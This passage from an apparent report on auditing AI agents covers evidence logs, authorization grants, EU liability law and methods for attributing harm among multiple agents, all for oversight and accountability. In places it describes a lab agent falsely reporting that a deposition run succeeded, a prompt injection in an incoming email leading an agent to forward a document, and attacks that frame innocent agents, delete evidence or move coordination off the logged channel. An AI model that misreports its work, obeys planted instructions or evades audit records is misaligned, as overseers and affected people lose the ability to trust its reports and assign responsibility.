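Now suppose both encoders are attached to the motor, which moves the arm through a belt. If the belt slips, the motor completes its turn but the arm stops short, and both encoders give the same false distance. Slips in 2% of movements add 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 1,900 cases in which the encoders agree on a wrong answer and the laser is right. The two earlier figures fall slightly, to 4,422 and 23, because they now cover only movements without a slip. The encoders are wrong in 1,923 of these 6,345 cases, or about 30%.

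The risk may be even greater when something has gone wrong, because a belt is especially likely to slip when the arm hits an obstacle, which is also when the arm is most likely to crush a crate.

Penkov and colleagues found a similar error in their coatings. They made two specimens from the same recipe, three hours apart. The thickness of the repeating layers agreed to within 0.8% between the specimens, but the layers were about 20% too thick in both. The recipe relied on recorded deposition rates that did not match the machine's actual rates, so both runs had the same error. X-ray measurements, which did not depend on the recorded rates, revealed it.

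Sensors can also share a power supply, a calibration file, a piece of software or an operator who can change their readings. Before accepting the value that most sensors report, an auditor should ask what single fault could have made them agree and look for other signs of it. For the crate, a surge in motor current at 34 cm would support the laser's reading. Adding a second laser would help less than adding a force sensor if dust could distort both lasers' readings.

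### Tests with laboratory equipment

Several tests in 2026 recorded language models operating real laboratory equipment. In the sputtering test, an electronic notebook logged which user made each change to its records and when. The agent could write only to its own project, and a person entered the measurements used to judge its work. This separation was useful because the agent claimed that a run had deposited part of a layer when it had deposited nothing. In another run, the machine completed every step with an empty sample holder and raised no alarm because it could not sense whether a sample was present.

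Penkov owns the company that sells the control software and the notebook. The paper reports 16 defects found during the work, several of them in that software, but nobody tried to break the software's protections.

In the microscope test, the harness took a set of linked measurements after each command that changed the instrument's state. It logged the command, its arguments, the result and the measurements. It also kept failed measurements and refused commands in the log. This record is much better than a list of commands, but it still depends on what the instrument can measure.

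In one trial, the operator secretly bent the microscope's tip. The agent noticed strange spikes in the electric current and suggested that the tip had a second point of contact, but never worked out that it was bent. Cheng and colleagues note that an agent cannot distinguish physical states that give the same readings. The same-records lemma implies that an auditor with only those readings cannot distinguish them either.

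Other systems protect the record of commands. *Lightfall* logged a model's calls to real X-ray equipment in May 2026, and the laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) cannot delete records or alter its own tool-call history. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* offers a common way for agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment, which could make records from different machines easier to compare. But a shared interface can provide only the measurements that a machine takes, so if the warehouse arm has no force sensor, the auditor will have no reading of how hard it pressed the crate.

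## Tying an effect to an agent when records are complete or missing

Once measurements or server logs establish that a crate broke or a file disappeared, an auditor still has to find out which agent caused it and who, if anyone, authorized the action. If the records needed to answer this are missing, European law now partly determines which party the uncertainty counts against.

### What the evidence must contain

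Zhao and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a firm's document agent can summarize the files in one folder and email them. Under the firm's policy P-7, a signed-in person must approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must be a grant from the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, and must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The table lists the evidence for one email, tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March 2026.

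| Field | Evidence for tx-19 | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | doc-agent 2.4.1 | Which tools and controls the agent had |
| Credential | A token for the agent, acting for the user Alvarez | Whether this agent or someone else made the request |
| Exact arguments | Recipient and attachment fingerprint | Whether the approval covered this document and this address |
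| Grant | g-5531, which Alvarez approved at 10:02:11 | Whether anyone authorized the email |
| Time | The agent's entry, at 10:02:14 | Whether the approval came first |
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which entries in different logs concern the same email |
| Observed effect | Delivery at 10:02:15, with the same fingerprint | Whether the email went out |
| Writer of each entry | The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway | Whether the audited party wrote all the evidence itself |

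The version number is useful only if the firm kept a record of what version 2.4.1 contained. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the run's record identify the model, its tool definitions, and controls such as the approval step. They note that draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards institute, cover only datasets and models and leave whole systems to future work.

Surapani and colleagues would also record where the content that prompted an action came from. Suppose an incoming message contains hidden instructions to forward a document. If the agent follows them, its credential is valid and its arguments are accurate, but it is using the user's authority for an outsider's purpose. Without a record of the message, an auditor might conclude that the user wanted the document sent.

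No single party can observe everything that happens when an agent acts. For example, a mail gateway has no record of who approved an email, and the agent can't confirm that it arrived. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records. Every request carries a shared correlation identifier, and the paper's main design stores the records separately from the agent.

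### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues divide the problem into five dimensions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

| Dimension | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage and record fidelity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear in the record |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide |
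| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from none to signatures |

Action coverage is the share of relevant actions with at least one field in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of required fields that survive for those actions.

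Suppose that an agent sends ten emails, and the auditor needs five fields for each: recipient, fingerprint, grant, time and delivery result. The log has entries for eight emails. Five entries are complete, and three contain only the recipient and the time. Then

action coverage = 8 / 10 = 0.80

record fidelity = (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.775

Both scores look fairly good, but only half of the emails have complete records. If the firm deleted the three poor entries, coverage would fall to 0.50 but fidelity would rise to 1, so an auditor who looked only at fidelity could rate a worse log higher.

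Coverage also depends on which actions count as relevant. The cleanup log has a coverage of 1 for tool calls and 0 for file deletions. Calculating either figure requires knowing how many actions took place, which the agent's own log can't show.

Lifecycle coverage has a similar weakness. A record that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or 1,000, so Nian and colleagues also measure how much of the run went unobserved. They call a system auditable if its scores meet thresholds that each deployment chooses, but they give no guidance on choosing them. Even a system with high average scores may lack the record needed to settle a particular dispute.

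A company cannot repair a poor record by signing it later. Nian and colleagues point out that a late signature protects a log only against changes made after it is signed.

### Why a shared account breaks the link

A mail gateway's log, like a file server's, can't distinguish an employee from an agent that uses the same account. A static API key, a fixed code that lets a program use a service, has the same weakness. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys unsuitable for agents because they don't convey identity and aren't cryptographically tied to their holder. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

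The draft recommends that an agent prove its identity with its own short-lived credential. The authorization server then issues an access token that identifies the agent and, if it is acting for someone, that person. A service that logs both identities can distinguish an email the agent wrote on Alvarez's behalf from one Alvarez wrote.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, is for platforms that run many agents per customer. It gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If platforms reused identifiers, an old entry about a retired agent could be mistaken for evidence against the agent that now has its identifier.

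The probability that an agent sent an unlogged email depends on how often its log misses emails, as well as on its share of the emails sent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends 95 of every 100 emails from a shared account and a person sends the other five. The agent's log misses 1% of the agent's emails and never includes the person's. Out of every 100 emails, those without a log entry would include, on average, 0.95 from the agent and 5 from the person. An email missing from the log would therefore be about 84% likely to be the person's. An auditor who considered only the agent's share of emails would wrongly conclude that it was 95% likely to be the agent's. Separate credentials for the agent and the person would avoid the need for such estimates.

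### A click and a grant

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own chat window before they act. The agent's software displays the button, chooses the description beside it and writes the record of the click. An auditor who finds "confirmed by Alvarez" in that log knows only that the software recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account. The auditor can't check what the screen showed or whether the agent then did what it had described.

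A grant from a separate server provides better evidence. Under one protocol that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the process could work like this:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to send a particular document to a particular address.
2. The server contacts the user directly, for example through an app on the user's phone.
3. The user approves or refuses, without giving the agent a password.
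4. The server records the decision and, if the user approved, issues a token.
5. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which checks it before sending the document.

The agent can't create this record alone. Kasselman and colleagues state that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and require the agent to tie those confirmations to a grant from the server. They acknowledge that this protocol fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation mid-task, and that the IETF may need to work on this further.

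A grant is useful as evidence only if it is specific. An ordinary access token may allow many transactions, so it might show that the agent could send email but not that anyone approved a particular message. The draft also describes transaction tokens, which apply to a single transaction and do not work if someone changes its details. A separate proposal submitted to the IETF goes further by pairing a signed record of the exact request, made before the agent sends it, with a record of the request that went out. By comparing the two, an auditor could detect a change of amount after approval, like the one Arslan found, but neither record would show what effect the request had.

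Agents can also obtain tokens on their own behalf, without a person's involvement. P-7 excludes these tokens, so an auditor who treats every valid token as a person's approval would miss violations.

Neither a click nor a grant shows that the person understood the request. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can lead to fatigue and superficial consent. To reduce the number of decisions, P-7 allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient. The auditor can still check each email against the list.

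### One claim in five states of evidence

The firm in the email case states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues first narrow this to a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This claim leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a batch.

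The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The table shows how the verdict depends on whether these records are complete or missing.

| State | Evidence | Verdict | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets it email any domain | Undecidable for March | All records of emails sent |
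| B | Three logs that agree about tx-19 | tx-19 complied | Matching grants for the other March deliveries |
| C | A confirmation click and a delivery for tx-23, but no grant in a complete server log | tx-23 violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted | None needed for the verdict |
| D | An entry for tx-31 without a grant or correlation identifier, and a server log with that hour missing | Undecidable for tx-31 | The lost hour of the server's log |
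| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email | A record of who or what sent it |

In state A, the auditor can criticize the configuration because the agent could email anyone, though its task involved only one outside lawyer. But the auditor can't tell from that permission what the agent sent in March.

The agent's entries in states C and D look similar, since neither names a grant. In state C, the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant, so the absence of a grant from the log proves the violation. In state D, the firm lost an hour of that log while moving its storage. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss as a record-keeping failure, but not as a violation of P-7.

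In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no matching grant, so the agent violated P-7 if it sent the email. An email sent by a person falls outside the claim.

After state C, the other emails no longer affect the verdict on March as a whole, but they still matter to anyone whose document went out in one of them.

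Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching and did not test the method on a working agent. Different teams at the firm supply the server and gateway logs, so they are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. An outsider who sued the firm would have to rely on it for all three logs.

If every log is missing, an auditor may sometimes be able to identify an agent from the text it produced. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a method some of them developed, which puts a faint statistical pattern into a model's choice of words. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.51% to 24.45%, far too low to support an accusation. The method must also be set up before the text is written, and it can't identify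 which agent deleted a file, because a deletion leaves no text to examine.

### Who bears the doubt

An auditor can answer "undecidable", but a court has to decide whether someone pays. In civil cases, the claimant usually has to prove the claim, so missing evidence tends to favor the defendant. Suppose a client's confidential document went out with tx-31. The client can show that a stranger received it, but any record of an approval would have been in the part of the server log that the firm lost. If the client has to prove that nobody approved the email, the client will probably lose.

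In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that agents shift the work of proving and repairing errors onto the people least able to inspect what happened. Someone affected by an agent's action may not be told about it, may have no identifier to quote in a complaint, and may not know of any way to get a correction. Of the 63 documents they examined, 40 clearly described how an agent's tool calls pass through the surrounding software, but only four clearly described independent checks on its work.

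Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a gap in a record should ever count as a violation. A court shouldn't find a violation as a fact from a gap alone, because the missing entries may have contained a valid grant. But it can require the party that lost the entries to bear the cost without deciding what they contained.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Three articles divide the work:

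- Article 12 requires that a system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release.
- Article 19 requires providers, which develop or market such systems, to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and normally for at least six months.
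- Article 26(6) places a similar duty, with the same minimum, on deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or screening job applicants. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include machinery and medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

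Zhao and colleagues note that whether these duties cover an agent depends on its use or product. The duties probably don't cover an agent that only clears old project folders, so the cleanup agent's company could keep no log without breaching them.

For the systems it covers, the Act is much more specific about keeping logs than about what they must contain. Article 12 sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether a log must include an email's recipient, the grant or the observed effect. A system could therefore meet Article 12's logging requirements without providing enough evidence to check P-7.

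The duties to keep logs may also fail to preserve the best evidence. They cover logs that the high-risk system itself generates, but not those of a separate file server. A deployer that rents an agent may control few of the agent's logs, and a six-month retention period can be too short if the harm is discovered late.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so it can cover an AI agent. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

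Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. A defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect if any of these conditions holds:

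- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

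These rules are more useful against a manufacturer that withholds a log than against one that never had it. A log that was never written is not at the defendant's disposal, so failing to produce it may not trigger the first presumption. A claimant might argue that a high-risk system without the logging required by Article 12 violates a mandatory safety rule. But the claimant would also have to show that the logging rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage, which is harder than for a rule about emergency stops. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove may work better, provided that other evidence makes a defect likely.

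The directive also covers only some defendants, and only natural persons can claim under it. The damage must be death, injury, or loss of property or data, with exclusions for professional use.

| Case | Would the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A defective robot arm injures a warehouse worker | Yes, against the manufacturer |
| A defective agent destroys someone's family photographs | Probably, because the data is private |
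| The cleanup agent deletes another team's 12 files | No, because the files are for professional use |
| Email tx-31 exposes a client's document | No, if the only harm is a breach of privacy or a financial loss |

Manufacturers bear the main liability, although importers and some others in the supply chain can be liable too. A company that only uses an agent isn't liable under the directive. It may become liable if it substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, but it's uncertain whether giving an agent new tools or instructions counts as a substantial modification.

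Claims against an operator therefore depend mostly on national law or a contract. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let a court presume a breach of duty if a defendant, including a deployer, disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system.

### Standards still in draft

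Technical standards could supply some of the detail that the law leaves out. Zhao and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, has been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and that a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September. They did not have access to either text.

The IETF's work is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, one of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with *AI Identity Management System*. An IETF draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty, even where it uses "must".

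The July version of the draft lists seven minimum items for an audit log:

- The agent's identifier.
- The user or system for which it acts, if any.
- The tool or resource.
- The requested action and the authorization decision.
- The time and a correlation identifier.
- Any assessment of risk that influenced the decision.
- Any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause.

A log with all seven items on the list could identify the agent and show that it had permission to send email. It could still omit the recipient and the attachment, so an auditor might not be able to tell whether the agent complied with P-7. The list also doesn't require a record of the effect. Kasselman and colleagues leave the format of policies and the criteria for compliance to each deployment.

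A general standard can't anticipate every company's rules, but it could require companies to identify the fields their own rules need. Zhao and colleagues suggest tying each approval to the exact arguments it covers. They also suggest that each deployment name a second writer, outside the agent's control, to keep a separate record of every class of consequential action, and that the two records be compared routinely.

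### Should a missing log count against the operator?

The operator decides what an agent records and can usually improve the records more cheaply than an outsider can investigate without them. If missing evidence always favors the operator, an operator can benefit from spending less on logging or from deleting logs. Presuming the operator is at fault when logs are missing would remove both benefits.

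Honest operators also lose logs when disks fail or staff make mistakes while moving storage, and privacy rules may require them to delete personal data. A strict presumption would make these operators pay for harm their agents may not have caused, and might lead cautious companies to record far more about employees and customers than they need.

The better rule depends partly on why logs go missing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the operator was at fault in 300 of 1,000 disputes and not in the other 700. Half of the operators at fault delete their logs, and accidents destroy 10% of the remaining logs in both groups. The log is then missing for 165 operators who were at fault (150 deletions and 15 accidents) and 70 who were not. Suppose also that courts decide correctly whenever a log survives and have no other evidence when it doesn't.

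Courts wrongly clear 165 operators if claimants have to prove fault, and wrongly hold 70 liable if they presume fault when a log is missing. But if only 10% of the operators at fault delete their logs, 57 of them have no log, so the presumption causes more errors than it prevents.

A presumption would also change how operators behave. If it stopped all deliberate deletion, logs would be missing only by accident, for 30 operators who were at fault and 70 who were not. The presumption would then be wrong in 70% of the cases where it applied, even though total errors would have fallen from 165 to 70. An effective rule could therefore look unfair to anyone who examined only the cases where courts applied it.

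A narrower presumption would protect honest operators better. A court could apply it only if the operator lost a record that it controlled and had a duty to keep, and that would probably have settled the disputed point. The claimant would also need independent evidence connecting the harm to the agent. The presumption could then cover only the missing fact, leaving the claimant to prove the rest of the case.

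The client affected by tx-31 has a good argument for such a presumption. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, the agent's log shows that it sent the email, and the firm lost the log that should have contained the grant. If the firm had a duty to keep that log, a court could presume that no grant existed. The firm could rebut this with a copy of the signed token or a record of the approval from Alvarez's phone.

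The fourth email in state E is harder to attribute, because the gateway connects it only to a shared account. Presuming that the agent sent it would encourage the firm to issue separate credentials, but the presumption might be wrong if a person sent the email. If the firm is responsible for both the agent and the person, a court may not need to know which of them sent it.

The timing of the loss should matter too. If a log expired on its normal schedule before anyone complained, its absence is weak evidence of fault. If the operator deleted it after receiving a complaint, a court has much better reason to hold the loss against the operator.

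## Dividing responsibility among several agents

The fourth email had a single sender, though who sent it is disputed. But when a team of agents causes harm, one agent may have made a bad plan, another issued the command, and a third failed to check it. The first research on this problem simplified it to finding one culprit.

### Naming one culprit from a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer practical questions (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). For each of the benchmark's 184 cases, three experts named the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

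This definition of responsibility is counterfactual. An agent's action is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded had that action been corrected. If a run contains several decisive errors, the agent that made the earliest one is responsible for the failure.

The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussing the cases. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the most serious mistake. The benchmark's correct answers are therefore partly matters of judgment.

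Language models then read the logs and tried to name the same agents and steps. The best method identified 53.5% of the agents and 14.2% of the steps. Du and Chen later repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model whose best scores were 51.1% for agents and 33.7% for steps. Current frontier models may do better. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists newer benchmarks and methods, including one that turns a flat log into a graph of causes.

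In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents that did the work to find the fault. Each agent reviews its own part of the session, writes a report and casts a private vote for the components it considers faulty. A vote counts most if the agent accuses only itself. In a system with seven possible sources of failure, such a vote has a weight of 0.75, compared with about 0.61 for a vote that accuses one other component.

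The team tested three models on 121 Who&When cases and on its own benchmark, which uses a simulated rehabilitation clinic and an existing trading system with 12 agents. The team planted faults, such as a news analyst that invents a corporate scandal, in both systems. In all nine combinations of model and test, independent voting was more accurate than a single model reading the whole log, by up to 50 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in eight of them.

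Reading one another's reports before voting made the agents less accurate, because they tended to agree on the same, often wrong, culprit. Letting them question one another did not restore their accuracy and cost much more.

Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions independently. If each of three agents has an independent 60% chance of naming the right culprit, at least two will be right 64.8% of the time. If the other two copy the first, the figure is 60%, and their agreement adds no evidence.

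POIROT's tally uses the true number of faulty components, which a real investigator wouldn't know. That number is always at least one, so POIROT always identifies at least one component as faulty. The single model had to return the exact set of faulty components by itself. An agent that wanted to hide its own fault would also have a vote in POIROT.

Of the 121 Who&When cases, 23 involved two agents, 89 involved three and nine involved four. As a baseline for these scores, picking an agent at random would identify the responsible agent about 36% of the time.

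### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen's system, Audita, can divide responsibility among several agents or assign it to none. It works in seven steps:

1. Each message between agents carries its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, the effect it should have and a signature. By citing an earlier message, the author admits to acting because of it.
2. A recorder collects the messages and delivery receipts, and regularly publishes a fingerprint that commits it to all of them. Messages that later fail a check become "suspect", and those that other records mention but nobody can produce become "missing". Only the rest count as certified evidence.
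3. Someone defines the harm as a condition that a computer can test, such as a robot coming within half a meter of a person. Audita follows the citations back from the harm to find the messages that led to it.
4. It drops any command whose intended effect did not happen or did not contribute to the harm.
5. It works out which of the remaining messages, if removed, would have prevented the harm.
6. It re-runs the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
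7. It checks separately whether each agent broke a duty that someone had registered in advance.

In step 5, a cause X\* is a minimal set of messages whose removal prevents the harm. Sometimes the test works only if certain other facts stay as they were. These form the witness set W\*. The degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. An agent receives the highest degree that any of its messages earns, or zero if none of them belongs to a cause.

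If one command caused the harm and removing it would have prevented the harm, its degree of responsibility is 1. If a backup program would have issued the same command in its absence, removing the first command alone no longer prevents the harm. The test then succeeds only if the backup is kept inactive, as it was in the real incident. The cause and the witness set each contain one item, so the degree is 1/2.

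In Audita's accident scenarios, removing a message never triggers another harmful one. The witness set is therefore empty, and the degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the cause.

### Two commands, each enough to cause the harm

Suppose planners A and B each order a warehouse arm to move too fast near a worker, and either order alone would be enough to injure the worker. A dispatcher combines the two orders into one instruction for the arm.

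| Removed | Does the injury still happen? |
|---|---|
| A's command | Yes, because of B's |
| B's command | Yes, because of A's |
| Both commands | No |

The planners' two commands together form a minimal cause, so each planner's degree of responsibility is 1/2. A method that removes one command at a time would clear both planners.

The dispatcher's degree is 1, because removing its instruction alone would have prevented the injury. Audita marks the dispatcher as a "conduit", meaning it faithfully passed on what it received. A high degree means the harm depended heavily on the agent's message, even if the agent did nothing wrong. The degrees are not shares of blame and can add up to more than one.

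Now suppose a safety lock stopped B's command from taking effect. The log's text could be identical, but step 4 removes B's command. A's degree becomes 1 and B's becomes 0, although B still broke the speed rule. Audita can make this distinction only with a reliable record of what the machine did, which is easier to get in a simulation than in a warehouse.

### A halt that nobody sent

In another case, a sensor detects a worker entering the arm's area. The rules require a supervisor agent to send a halt within a set time, but it sends nothing. The arm continues with an earlier movement command and hits the worker.

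An ordinary log has no entry for the halt. Audita can still include it as a possible cause, because the list of registered duties shows that the supervisor should have sent one. The injury required both the movement command and the missing halt:

injury = movement command AND no halt

Either removing the movement command or adding the halt prevents the injury, so each has a degree of 1. For the second test, Audita runs the approved supervisor program on the recorded sensor readings to find out what halt it would have sent.

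Only the supervisor broke a duty. The agent that ordered the movement was involved in the injury, but Audita does not find it culpable, because culpability requires both a degree above zero and a breach of duty.

The finding of culpability depends heavily on which duties someone registered. When Du and Chen kept the causes fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of incidents. If the cleanup agent's company had never required a second agent to check bulk deletions, Audita could not find the second agent responsible for skipping the check.

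### Framing an agent and deleting evidence

An attacker can make an innocent agent a real cause of harm. For example, the attacker's agent might issue a dangerous command only after it receives a routine message from the victim, and cite that message in the command, with every signature valid. The harm would not have happened without the routine message, so the victim's degree of responsibility is correctly 1.

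In a second attack, the attacker gives no harmful command. Suppose a robot is speeding and the attacker is expected to send another machine into its path, which would cause a collision whatever the victim does. The attacker instead holds that machine back, so the collision now depends on the victim's routine command.

Du and Chen prove several limits on what such attackers can achieve:

- Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own certified messages, or its failure to send a required one, broke a registered duty. An agent that kept to its duties can be involved but not culpable.
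- If colluding agents depart from their declared normal behavior and thereby raise a compliant agent's degree, Audita can identify a minimal set of departures that explains the increase. It can also grade the colluders' responsibility for the framing.
- Attackers cannot use that second analysis to make a compliant agent culpable of the framing, or change its grades by adding irrelevant actions.
- Deleting evidence from a sealed record cannot produce a clean acquittal. If someone deletes B's speed command, A's degree changes from 1/2 to a range of 1/2 to 1, and Audita reports whose message is missing.

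Du and Chen acknowledge that the first guarantee follows largely from how they define culpability. The guarantees also assume that nobody steals a signing key.

In 600 simulated incidents, the two framing attacks always raised the victim's degree to 1, but Audita never found the victim culpable. In another 330, the attacker tried to shift blame for the framing onto a third agent. Audita named the attacker every time and never found the third agent culpable. Forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 tests on an unsigned copy of the record but changed nothing in the signed version. When the team deleted evidence in 450 tests, the reported range always included the true degree. Because Du and Chen derived the framing attacks from their theorems, these tests check the software but do not show how it would handle an attack nobody had anticipated.

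### Harmful errors that follow the rules

Suppose an agent calculates how much weight a shelf can hold. It follows every required step but makes an honest mistake, and the shelf collapses. A company might want an audit to clear every agent that kept to its duties and convict every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. No audit can do both here, because this agent belongs to both groups.

Du and Chen call this conflict the completeness barrier. They prove that if rule-following agents can make harmful mistakes, no standard based only on an agent's certified messages and inputs can meet both requirements.

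They also show that closing the gap would require the auditor to check answers. Suppose an audit met both requirements. Someone could then test a proposed weight limit by writing a record in which a rule-following agent reached that limit and a shelf was loaded accordingly. The audit would convict the agent only if the limit was wrong. Convicting every harmful error is therefore at least as hard as checking the answers to the original task.

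An engineer can repeat the calculation for a shelf, but checking original research may be nearly as hard as doing it. The people who audited research projects for sabotage had most of the evidence and still missed most of the planted flaws.

More logging can help when a record lacks a field, but cannot remove the completeness barrier. An agent that deliberately gave a wrong answer, with reasoning that followed every rule, could leave the same record as one that made an honest mistake. The company could require a second agent to check each calculation, which would make skipping the check a breach. But if both agents followed the rules and reached the same wrong answer, Audita would still clear them.

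### Audita's test results

Du and Chen used two main sets of tests. In the first, they introduced faults while six language-model agents solved school math problems from GSM8K, a public collection. The second was CulpaBench, their own benchmark of accidents involving simulated robots in a simulated facility.

The table gives the responsibility error, the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. The accident column averages over five patterns, with 300 incidents of each. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each agent adds to every possible group of the others.

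| Method | Math problems | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one cause at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without the duty test | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita with access to correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without correct answers | 0.159 | not reported |

Audita's perfect score on the accidents shows that it applies its own definition of responsibility correctly. Separate code calculated the true degrees of responsibility from the same definition. A court or an accident investigator might define responsibility differently. The scoring also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the judge names one culprit even when two agents share responsibility. In 138 of the 145 harmful math incidents, both a solver and the agent that combined the solvers' answers were responsible.

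Audita's advantage did not hold on the math problems with the smallest model, where its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents had two causes that were each sufficient on their own, so Du and Chen took that pattern from legal and philosophical writing. Only one accident involved a chain of delegation, though such chains may be more common among AI agents.

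In tests on 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed no agent, but the model judges blamed one in every run. They did so in all three formats from the Who&When study, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Newer judges might do better, but an investigator should test them on accidents that no agent caused before relying on their answers.

The judges also had trouble with omissions. In 74 incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because an agent had not sent a required halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the agent that had failed to act. Audita correctly blamed only the omission.

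The Who&When logs are unsigned and cannot be re-run. On these logs, a reduced version of Audita identified 40.8% of the culprits, while the judges identified 41.3% to 51.1%. Audita therefore has no advantage when an investigator has only an ordinary log.

Re-running an incident exactly also requires fixing the model versions and random seeds and running one replay at a time. If a hosted model gives varying results, Audita has to estimate the change in risk from repeated runs. By the paper's formula, with 100 runs of each version and a 5% error limit, the observed fall in risk must exceed the chosen margin by about 30 percentage points, so Audita could miss many smaller causes.

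The search also becomes slow when many messages could have contributed. It took 0.92 seconds with eight candidate causes and 62.1 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate. At that rate, 20 candidates would take more than an hour. An exhaustive search over the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would be impossible.

### Influence outside the recorded channel

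Audita assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. If one agent leaves a note in a shared folder and another acts on it, the second agent's message may not cite the note. In that case, Audita cannot trace the action back to the first agent.

Du and Chen deliberately violated this assumption by moving 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel, which hid 0.157 of the responsibility from Audita. Audita never assigned an agent too much responsibility in the 1,200 test incidents. Du and Chen conclude that hidden influence makes Audita's verdicts less complete but not unfair. They report only these totals and don't explain which messages they moved or how responsibility was distributed in those incidents.

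That conclusion may not apply to every incident. Suppose planner B changes the arm's speed through a shared settings file instead of a message, so the record contains only A's command. Audita's result for A is then wrong whether or not the replay includes the changed file. If the replay leaves out the file, removing A's command prevents the injury, and A's degree rises from 1/2 to 1. If the replay includes it, removing A's command alone makes no difference, and Audita does not report A as a cause.

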